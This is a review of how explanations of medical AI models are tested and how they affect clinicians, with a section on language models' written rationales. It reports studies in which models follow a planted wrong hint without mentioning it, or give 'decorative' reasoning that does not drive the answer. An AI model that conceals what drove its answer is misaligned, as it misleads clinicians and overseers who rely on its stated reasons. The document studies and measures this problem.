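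Looking at heat maps from many images together may help reveal shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into segments and collects their average heat-map values in a table. This revealed a shortcut that affected accuracy so little that an ordinary performance test could have missed it. Finding shortcuts without such tools is slow. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, notes that heat maps have exposed visible shortcuts in medical models, but only after experts reviewed large sets of maps.

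Developers can also build a model to give reassuring explanations regardless of what it relies on. Even honest attempts to improve a model may change its explanations more than its behaviour. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested training methods meant to make networks rely on the object in an image instead of a planted shortcut. The methods that acted directly on the explanations increased the share of importance assigned to the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the answer improved by at most 1.6 points on average.

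### From test models to clinical ones

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off between using realistic data and knowing the correct explanation. Researchers rarely know how real patient data arose, so the more realistic the test data are, the harder it usually is to identify the correct explanation.

A method's failure in a simple test is a better guide to how it will perform on clinical models than a success is. If a method can't distinguish a learned shortcut from a harmless watermark in a controlled experiment, a hospital has little reason to trust it to find an unknown shortcut. A method that accurately explains a simple model, such as a readable sum of curves, may still fail on a deep network, in which many inputs may interact.

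The error rates don't carry over to other models. LIME's tau of 0.63 was measured on one survey model with one way of coding the data, so it can't be used to estimate how reliable a sepsis explanation is. The hospital tag was also an unusually strong shortcut, because it could change most predictions by itself. In a clinical model, a shortcut may shift the predicted risk by only a few points and act together with real signs of disease, which would make it harder to find.

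Outside the laboratory, explanation methods have also found shortcuts that nobody planted. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) used a generative model to alter parts of CT scans and measured how the predictions of Sybil, a lung cancer risk model, changed. In one patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two electrodes for a heart tracing, which were outside the body. In another scan, the most influential region contained what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown. A person could recognise these shortcuts once the method had located them. However, because the full set of shortcuts was unknown, the audit could not show how many it had missed.

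## Tests on clinical models whose reasoning is unknown

When a hospital already uses a sepsis score or an X-ray reader, researchers have no record of the model's true reasoning to check an explanation against. They instead test for properties that a faithful explanation should have. They remove the inputs that an explanation lists and see whether the output moves, or scramble the network's weights and see whether the heat map changes. They also rerun the explanation method to see whether it gives the same result, or compare the explanation with an expert's markings. For written rationales, they change a fact or add a misleading hint. A bad explanation can pass any of these checks and a good one can fail most of them, so the details of each procedure matter.

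### Removing the inputs that an explanation lists

If an input drove a prediction, removing it should change the output. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025), a paper on text models, uses two scores based on this idea:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top-ranked inputs)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top-ranked inputs alone)

Here f(x) is the original output. High comprehensiveness means the output depends on the listed inputs. A sufficiency close to zero means these inputs alone are enough to produce the output.

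Suppose an explanation of the lactate and blood pressure model lists only high lactate. Removing high lactate lowers the patient's estimated risk from 60% to 20%, so comprehensiveness is 40 points. Keeping only high lactate also gives a risk of 20%, so sufficiency is 40 points too. The explanation is good by the first score but incomplete by the second. Both results are correct, because lactate matters but works mainly in combination with low blood pressure. In the variant of the model that gives 60% for either sign alone, the same explanation scores zero on both, so it looks complete even though lactate looks unimportant.

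Papers calculate and interpret these scores differently, so comparing their figures requires checking the formulas first. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides both scores by the original output, which turns 40 points into 0.67. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), a study of medical reports, describes a faithful explanation as having high sufficiency, although a low value is better in the formula above. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) define a fidelity score that equals 1 when removing the top inputs changes nothing, yet they interpret a score near 1 as evidence that those inputs matter.

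For images, evaluators usually remove pixels gradually, from the most to the least important, and plot how the output falls. A small area under this deletion curve counts as good. They can also start from a blank or blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order, and a large area then counts as good.

Infidelity, a score that Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues use in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, checks the size of the contributions as well as their order:

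infidelity = E[ (e·g − (f(x) − f(x − e)))² ]

In this formula, g is the list of contributions, e is a random change to the input and E is the average over many such changes. The explanation predicts that the output will change by e·g, and the actual change is f(x) − f(x − e). Suppose e switches off lactate, blood pressure or both, with equal probability. SHAP's contributions of 25 points per sign are then wrong by 15, 15 and 0 points in the three cases, which gives an infidelity of 150. Contributions of 30 points per sign are wrong by 10 points each time and score 100, the lowest possible value for these changes. If e always switched off just one sign, contributions of 40 points per sign would score 0. The evaluator's choice of changes therefore determines which explanation scores best, much as the kernel width determines LIME's coefficients.

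In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 467 hospital discharge notes from patients with kidney stones to predict whether a stay was longer than the median. For 20 notes, they removed LIME's ten highest-ranked words one at a time. The model's confidence fell sharply after the first one or two words and barely changed after the third or fourth. Removing random words lowered it more gradually. LIME had found a few words that affected the output more than most, but the rest of each ten-word list added little.

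The words LIME ranked highly included "no", "and", "Your" and stray underscores. Miok and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the method, but listing these words would be faithful if the model did rely on them. That is possible, because a classifier can use formatting, and "no" is important in a phrase such as "no fever".

### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Removing features produces inputs unlike those in the model's training data, so a drop in the output may reflect the damage to the input rather than the loss of information. Miok and colleagues wrote a short note about an invented patient with chest pain and used LIME to mask random words in 500 copies. The model predicted a long stay with a probability above 75% for 86 of these copies (17.2%), including some with only ten words left. LIME fits its explanations to outputs like these, and a removal test then uses similar outputs to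 grade the explanations.

Some remedies make the removal less disruptive. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* adds "soft" versions of both scores. To calculate soft comprehensiveness, the software blanks out random parts of each word's numerical representation instead of deleting whole words, and it blanks out more for words with higher importance. ROAD, short for remove and debias, fills gaps in an image with noisy estimates of the missing pixels. For vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a breast MRI study, recommends making the network skip the removed patches instead of painting over them. Medical imaging researchers rarely do this yet.

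A more thorough remedy is to train a new model on the damaged inputs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name ROAR (remove and retrain). As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the evaluator takes three steps:

1. Mask the top-ranked k% of inputs in the data.
2. Train a fresh model on the masked data and measure its accuracy.
3. Compare this with the accuracy of a model trained after masking a random k%.

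If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall much further than it does with random masking. A companion test, KAR (keep and retrain), keeps only the top k%, and the new model should still learn the task. Hooker and colleagues found that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, since testing five methods and a random ranking at five levels of masking requires training 30 new models. The results also describe those new models rather than the one in use. If the original model relied on haemoglobin and the evaluator masks it, a retrained model can switch to haematocrit and lose almost no accuracy, so a faithful explanation would fail the test.

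The mask can also leak information, because a black strip in place of a chest drain still has the shape of a drain. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), ROAR can rank the same method highly when evaluators remove the most important pixels first and poorly when they start with the least important. ROAD fills in the removed pixels to prevent the leak, but its results also vary between datasets, models and stages of training.

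*Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025), a review of 67 studies, also relies on a removal test to assess explanations in medical imaging. Its fidelity score is the correlation between the importance a method gives to parts of an image and the change in output when software covers those parts. The pooled scores were 0.81 for LIME, 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for SHAP. The review's claim that LIME and SHAP are only 30 to 40% faithful therefore contradicts its own figure for LIME, and a correlation of 0.38 does not mean that 38% of explanations are right. LIME's higher score is unsurprising, since LIME itself works by covering parts of the image.

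### Scrambling the network

A heat map that reflects what a network has learned should change when someone destroys that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Several widely used methods still produced similar-looking maps, which suggests that those maps largely reflected features of the image itself, such as its edges.

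Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, applied the weight test to Integrated Gradients maps from three networks. The correlation between maps before and after scrambling the weights was 0.512 for DenseNet-121, which they count as a marginal failure. Two newer designs did better, with 0.263 for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and −0.164 for Swin-B. They advise more caution with DenseNet-121's maps.

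A correlation of 0.512 means that one map accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Some of this correlation may come from the design of Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each pixel's gradients by the difference between that pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, bright parts of the film can therefore stand out whatever the network's weights are. The threshold for passing is also a convention, so the difference between the networks' results is more informative than whether one of them passes.

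Passing this test is weak evidence that a map describes the network correctly. A map of random dots, drawn afresh each time, would pass easily because its correlation with any other map would be near zero. The test can still identify maps that hardly depend on the network.

### Repeated runs, small changes and conflicting methods

SHAP's explanations of the diabetes and credit models varied between reruns on the same case. To measure the effect of small changes to the input instead, Kowsar and colleagues calculate

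sensitivity = max ‖g(x + e) − g(x)‖

where the maximum is over all changes e up to a chosen size. The score is the largest change in the map that a small amount of noise can cause, so lower is better.

Their 2026 benchmark compared 11 heat-map methods on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and on ten medical datasets that included CT, retinal, skin, microscope and ultrasound images. They tested three networks: the convolutional network ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, which is trained to match images with text. The team ranked each method on six scores, including deletion, insertion, infidelity and sensitivity, and averaged the ranks.

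No method ranked first for every network and dataset. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on photographs but 7.78 on CT images. Across all the datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first for ResNet-50 but near the bottom for ViT-Base. Grad-CAM ranked first for ViT-Base, and occlusion ranked first for CLIP. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method with good results on one network will work on another, even if both networks analyze the same kind of scan.

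A good score for faithfulness, measured as infidelity, did not predict a good score for stability, measured as sensitivity. Infidelity was similar across the methods, while sensitivity varied almost tenfold. Occlusion's sensitivity was exactly zero with ResNet-50 but almost 0.5 with the other two networks. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the zero to the fixed order in which occlusion covers patches, but that order was the same for all three networks, so it can't be the full explanation.

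The benchmark has two limits for clinical use. Its medical images had low resolution, and the team enlarged them for the networks. The team also scored only correctly classified images, so the results don't cover misclassified ones, where a warning would help a clinician most.

A stability score can also be high when an explanation has no content. Ralinirina and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition levels in regions of Madagascar. They added noise to each record and compared the explanations before and after, on a scale where 1 means no change. For a random forest, SHAP scored 0.90 and LIME 0.70. For boosted trees, SHAP scored 0.98, but in some cases TreeSHAP had given every input an importance of zero. Two all-zero explanations are identical, so they count as perfectly stable. The records describe regions, not patients, but stability scores for clinical models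 could have the same problem.

Instability can come from the model rather than the explanation. If a tiny rise in potassium takes a patient across a branch in a decision tree, the model's calculation changes, and a faithful explanation should change with it. An evaluator can check whether the output also changes. If it doesn't, the explanation is more likely to be at fault, although a model can also reach the same output by another route.

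Disagreement between methods is just as hard to interpret. SHAP and LIME gave different main reasons for the prediction about the same heart-disease patient, and neither was necessarily wrong. Methods can also agree because they share a flaw. In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, five methods all marked the watermark as important, whether or not the network had learned it as a shortcut.

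### Comparing heat maps with experts' markings

In many imaging studies, experts outline the disease and researchers measure how well the heat map matches their outline. Suppose a radiologist outlines 400 pixels, the map highlights 800, and 300 pixels are in both.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | Shared pixels / pixels in either area | 300 / 900 = 0.33 |
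| Dice | 2 × shared pixels / sum of the two areas | 600 / 1,200 = 0.50 |
| Pointing game | Is the map's brightest pixel inside the outline? | Yes or no |

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven methods with a benchmark set by radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and its maps matched the benchmark better when the model was more confident. *XBench* (2025) used 12,601 cases with 36 findings to test seven newer models trained on images and text, and also found poor results for small and diffuse abnormalities. Some of the poor overlap on small nodules is inevitable with Grad-CAM because its grid is coarse.

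An expert's outline shows where the disease is but not which pixels the network used. If a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains, a faithful map would highlight the drain and overlap poorly with the outline. Even a program that ignored the network would score well by colouring in the usual location of the disease. Low overlap may therefore reflect a fault in the model, in the explanation method or in neither.

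Jin, Li and Hamarneh make this distinction in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, a 2022 study of 16 heat-map methods. They argue that human annotations can measure only plausibility, because annotators don't know how the model reaches its decision. Their network graded brain tumours from four types of MRI scan per patient, with about 88% accuracy. Six neurosurgeons rated how closely the maps matched their own judgement.

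One of the surgeons said that 90% of the time spent reading such scans went on T1C, a type that uses a contrast agent. In the same study, a map that located the tumour very well on another type, FLAIR, scored 75 out of 100 because the surgeon thought it should have prioritised T1C. But if the network had relied mainly on FLAIR, the map was right about the network and lost marks for differing from the surgeon's practice.

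To measure faithfulness separately, Jin and colleagues blanked out every combination of the four scan types and calculated each type's contribution to the network's accuracy, called its Shapley value. They then checked whether the heat maps ranked the types in the same order. This test needs no expert, but a blank scan is an unnatural input, and a type that matters little on average may still determine the result for one patient. Jin and colleagues concluded that none of the 16 methods met the clinical requirement of correctly indicating how the model decided or how good its decision was.

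Zain and colleagues checked whether the overlap between a network's importance map and the areas radiologists marked can warn a reader that a prediction is wrong. They made 1,528 maps for a public set of chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. Even when the prediction was correct, on average at most about 15% of the map's total importance lay inside the boxes. When a network reported the wrong finding, its map still concentrated on real abnormalities more than chance would predict. For the Swin-B network, the map highlighted the right area in about 51% of missed findings, including every missed case of an enlarged heart.

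Reassuring maps therefore often accompanied errors. The audit used coarse boxes and one dataset, and its selection rule left out pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. They still show that a reviewer should not approve a model just because its maps fall in sensible places.

### Changing the facts behind a written rationale

A written rationale names the facts that supposedly led to an answer, so researchers can remove one of them and ask again. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with six language models and 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered and cited about five clinical concepts. The team deleted each concept from the question in turn and calculated

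score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

In one case, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormal great vessel of the heart. GPT-4o-mini answered that the baby would have low parathyroid hormone, a sign of DiGeorge syndrome. Deleting the heart defect changed the answer, but deleting the jaw and palate findings did not. Three of the five cited concepts counted as necessary, giving a score of 0.6. The other two necessary concepts were DiGeorge syndrome and the hormone deficiency, which are conclusions drawn from the case rather than findings in it, so it is unclear what removing them tested.

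Across all questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts were necessary. Correct answers had a lower score than wrong ones (0.21 against 0.40), and Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But correct answers could score lower even without shortcuts, because a straightforward case often contains several signs of the same disease, and removing any one of them doesn't change the answer. This fits their finding that harder questions had higher scores.

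Chance may also have inflated some scores. OpenBioLLM gave the same answer in only about 73% of repeated runs of an unchanged question. If the removal test used the same random settings, about 27% of the model's answers would have changed with nothing removed, which is close to its score of 28%. MedGemma's score of 23% is more informative because its answers were 96% consistent.

Pairs of models in the study agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 9% of their cited concepts. Repeated runs of the same model also shared only 3 to 13% of their concepts, so the difference between models may be largely in the wording.

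Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed facts instead of deleting them. They reversed a negation or a severity, or changed the patient's age or sex, and then checked both the rationale and the answer. Their main measure is

decoupling rate = P(the rationale does not register the change and the answer stays the same)

For example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form and answered with the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the team could read, the decoupling rate was 72.9%. The rationale mentioned the new detail in 10.5% of cases, and in the remaining 17% or so the answer changed but the rationale didn't mention the detail. The decoupling rate was similar, at 74.3%, when another language model judged the rationales by meaning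 instead of by matching words.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and the criticism is that the rationale didn't mention the change. But a faithful rationale could omit a new age that makes no difference to the treatment, so the 72.9% probably includes some faithful rationales.

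Two further tests do not depend on what the rationale mentions. Xu and colleagues deleted, altered or reordered steps in the models' own reasoning and let them continue. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. Asking nine of the models to answer without any reasoning also made almost no difference to their median accuracy. The models still had the question, however, and may have worked out the answer again. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the answer, though they add that it may still help a reader check the answer.

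### Planting a hint

Another approach is to add a cue that should not affect the answer and check whether the model's rationale mentions its influence. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, the models answered 86 to 92% correctly. The team then added a line stating that a wrong option was correct.

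| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | About half the time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

In most of these rationales, a clinician would have seen a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign of the cue that led to it. Telling a model outright which option is correct is artificial, but a referral letter with a mistaken diagnosis could have a similar effect. A subtler cue had little influence. When option B was the correct answer to every example question, the models rarely chose B wrongly afterwards. All three developers have since released newer models, so the percentages describe an earlier generation.

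*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a rationale can be faithful without naming the hint. A model might use the hint to choose which option to examine and then give the medical considerations that determined its answer. Such a rationale would be incomplete but not false. A clinician would still want to know about the hint, so the test measures something useful even if it is stricter than faithfulness requires.

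A model can also mention a misleading hint and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested image-reading models on simple pictures of coloured shapes. With a misleading mark on the image, Qwen2.5-VL chose the wrong colour in 44 of 50 scenes and failed to mention the mark in 40 of those. When the team added a misleading sentence, the model was wrong in 49 scenes, but only six of its explanations mentioned neither cue. Most mentioned only the sentence. A score based on disclosure alone would have shown a large improvement even though errors increased. When the team asked the model to state its evidence and any cues on a smaller set of 40 scenes, it was still wrong in 39, though it mentioned at least one cue each time.

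### Editing the rationale itself

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, in *Position, Not Provenance*, provide evidence that stated reasoning can affect the answer. They tested two medical models that read images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, with 1,000 questions about scans for each. A separate language model changed one clinical detail in the reasoning and identified the answer the edited text implied. The tested model then received the edited text either as evidence in a new prompt or as the beginning of its own response, with only the answer left to write.

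| Model | Adopted the implied answer when the text was labelled as evidence | Adopted it when the text was the model's own response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

When the models received the text as evidence, rewording it without changing its meaning altered fewer than 3% of answers, so the edited detail caused most of the effect. Both models were least likely to follow edits that swapped left and right, the kind of error that could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

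The contrast with Xu and colleagues may come from the task. A text question remains fully readable when the reasoning is damaged, but a model that is unsure what a scan shows may depend more on its written description of the scan. The edits by Bhowal and colleagues also changed the finding that implied the answer, whereas deleting a step may leave the conclusion intact. The size of the effect for LLaVA-Med shows how much a verdict can depend on how the text is given to the model. Changing a model's answer by editing its rationale shows that text can steer the model, but doesn't prove that the original rationale was the reason for the original answer.

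### How to read a pass or a fail

| Check | What a pass shows | What a fail may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the listed inputs | The output depends on them | They matter little, or other inputs can replace them |
| Keeping only the listed inputs | They are enough for the output | The list is incomplete, or the stripped-down input is too unnatural |
| Retraining after removal | The listed inputs hold information that the rest lack | The ranking is poor, or related inputs or the mask hold the same information |
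| Scrambling the weights | The map depends on the trained network | Much of the map comes from the image or the method |
| Repeated runs and small changes | The explanation is repeatable, even if it is wrong | The method is unstable, or the model itself behaves differently after the change |
| Agreement between methods | The methods share a result, or a flaw | One of them is wrong, or they measure different things |
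| Overlap with expert markings | The map looks plausible | The model uses a shortcut, the map is coarse, or the method is unfaithful |
| Removing or changing a cited fact | The answer depends on that fact, provided that unchanged reruns agree | The fact is decorative, or other facts support the same answer |
| Planting a hint | The rationale discloses the hint, though the model may still follow it | The rationale leaves out something that influenced the answer |
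| Editing the rationale | The text can steer the answer | The answer does not depend on the text, or the model works it out again from the case |

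## Experiments on how explanations change clinicians' decisions

Clinicians who see an AI prediction with an explanation often do better than clinicians without AI, but the prediction alone may account for all of the improvement. To measure what the explanation adds, an experiment has to compare clinicians who see it with clinicians who see the same prediction without it.

The experiment also has to include wrong predictions. An explanation that simply persuades people to follow the AI will raise their accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong. Its average effect is

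average effect = p × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − p) × (loss when the AI is wrong)

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right. Suppose an explanation adds 5 percentage points to doctors' accuracy when the AI is right and costs them 20 when it is wrong. With an AI that is right in 90% of cases, the explanation raises accuracy by 2.5 points on average. With one that is right in 70%, it lowers accuracy by 2.5 points.

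Researchers usually choose the cases, so they partly determine whether an explanation looks helpful. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study in which all of the diagnostic advice was correct, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong). The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice would have different consequences.

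### What an explanation adds to a prediction

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies, including one that measured the effect of a heat map separately from that of the AI prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map added. The gain from adding the heat map was about 7 of 875 readings and was not statistically significant. When the heat map led surgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

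The surgeons in that study always saw the heat map last, after they had considered the prediction. They may have been reluctant to revise their answers again, so showing the map together with the prediction might have had a larger effect, whether helpful or harmful.

Dermatologists gained somewhat more from explanations in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study with 76 participants. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased cases and the share of healthy cases classified correctly. Individual results varied widely, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same.

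An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024), found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, but neither result shows that the diagnoses improved.

The best evidence that heat maps can help comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They randomly assigned 113 US radiologists to see either an AI score alone or the same score with a heat map. Each radiologist looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% without heat maps and 83.8% with them, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups took about ten seconds per X-ray.

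Both groups detected 90.4% of the films with lesions, so the whole gain came from films without lesions. We can infer from these figures that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion on about 32% of lesion-free films when they had no heat maps and 23% when they did. Using heat maps would spare some patients an unnecessary CT scan, but would not help radiologists find more disease.

The AI was wrong on five of the 50 films, judging by its published accuracy. Radiologists with heat maps followed correct predictions more often (82.1%, compared with 72.4%) but overruled wrong ones less often (50.8%, compared with 57.7%). That works out to about 4.4 more correct readings per radiologist where the AI was right and 0.3 fewer where it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, the heat maps would still raise the share of correct readings.

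The paper's discussion attributes the gains partly to people overruling more of the wrong predictions, but the radiologists' results do not support this. In a parallel experiment, factory workers inspecting circuit boards with heat maps did overrule more wrong predictions, 96.9% compared with 86.4% for those without. The results probably differ because a worker can check the marked spot for a missing component, while a faint shadow on an X-ray is much harder to judge.

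### Whether explanations expose a wrong prediction

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each case.

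All the clinicians first saw two cases without AI, and their accuracy on these was 73.0%. They then saw three cases with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to receive heat-map explanations with all six predictions. The table gives the change in accuracy from 73.0% in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

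| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Given this interval, explanations could have protected clinicians by up to about seven points, but clinicians with explanations still did much worse than clinicians without AI.

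The result is striking because the heat maps showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice that the model was using the wrong features and to stop relying on it.

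The participants were hospital clinicians who may not have known how to read such a map, and the researchers noted that other specialists might have understood the explanations better. However, Ud Din and colleagues describe a similar result from 92 radiologists, who made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers in that study designed the explanations by hand, so it tested how people respond to such displays, not the output of a particular explanation method.

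One possible reason comes from an eye-tracking study that the review also cites, in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

More detailed explanations may even make clinicians less accurate. In another of the reviewed studies, 28 clinicians assessed breast-cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location and then a more detailed map. Their diagnoses were less accurate with the fuller explanations than with the simplest AI display, and they found the fuller explanations harder to understand.

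Explanations of wrong predictions can help people. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. In some tasks, their first judgement and the AI's prediction were both wrong, but they changed to the correct answer after seeing the explanation, apparently because it led them to reconsider the report.

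### Written rationales for lay people

Fluent text may be more persuasive than a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, along with similar images and predictions without explanations, in 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title on 4 August 2026. The detailed figures here come from the 2025 preprint, but the published abstract gives the same numbers of participants and the same main results.

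The lay participants each judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two, which is close to its normal accuracy. They randomly assigned each person to one of four displays:

- the prediction with the model's confidence
- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map
- the prediction with three similar images that had the predicted label
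- the prediction with a rationale written by GPT-4V, a language model that can also read images

The researchers gave GPT-4V the lesion image and their own image classifier's diagnosis, and asked it to explain that diagnosis even when the classifier was wrong. For one harmless but irregular mole that the classifier had labelled as melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. According to Xu and colleagues, the rationales rarely included invented features, but they often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

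Across all displays, AI assistance raised lay participants' accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

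Across the four displays, the more a display helped when the AI was right, the more harm it did when the AI was wrong. One would expect this if the explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the AI, without helping them tell good predictions from bad ones.

The differences between displays are less certain than the overall effect of AI. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between the four displays across all images. But rationales caused a significantly larger drop in accuracy than bare predictions did when the AI was wrong rather than right.

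Compared with a bare prediction, adding a rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. By the formula, rationales would raise average accuracy if the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases and people reacted to it in the same way. But average accuracy gives every error the same weight, even though a missed melanoma can be fatal, and most of the improvement from AI came from recognising harmless moles.

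Lay participants also had trouble judging the quality of a rationale. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for correctness and for how much it would support a diagnosis. When the AI was right, people shown poorly rated rationales did about 12 points better than people shown poorly rated heat maps. When the AI was wrong, rationales weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

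The results do not show that the similar images were one-sided. The software retrieved only images with the predicted label, so every example supported the AI's diagnosis. If the AI labeled a harmless mole as melanoma, the person saw three melanomas and no harmless moles to compare it with.

### Written rationales for physicians

The physicians had a harder task: they saw 12 images of skin diseases without any patient history and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. Physicians shown only the AI's prediction gained 25.8 points, while those also shown a written rationale gained 17.7.

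Adam Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT News, that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They did on average, but the 8.1-point deficit with rationales was not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with rationales to 4.4 points better, so the trial doesn't establish that rationales make physicians perform worse.

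The overall gains also depend heavily on which cases were selected. The researchers chose images so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time, but on the full test data its balanced accuracy was only 48% for the study's four main diseases. Physicians who used it on ordinary patients would probably gain much less.

Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice because they check it against their own knowledge. This is plausible, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose. If they would have diagnosed only about 11.5% of the images the AI got wrong correctly without its help, following it every time could have lowered their accuracy on those images by at most about 11.5 percentage points. Lay participants started near 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

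A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise matters, because the students did the same task. They were more likely than physicians to count as "deferential", meaning that they were correct only on images the AI also got right. However, this measure partly reflects skill, because a physician who ignores a wrong prediction and types a different wrong diagnosis also counts as deferential. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any AI advice.

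Rationales may have helped physicians judge how confident to be. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (correlation 0.08). With rationales the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. Accuracy scores do not capture this benefit, but a physician who is less confident in a wrong diagnosis is more likely to ask for a second opinion.

### Whether the AI should speak first

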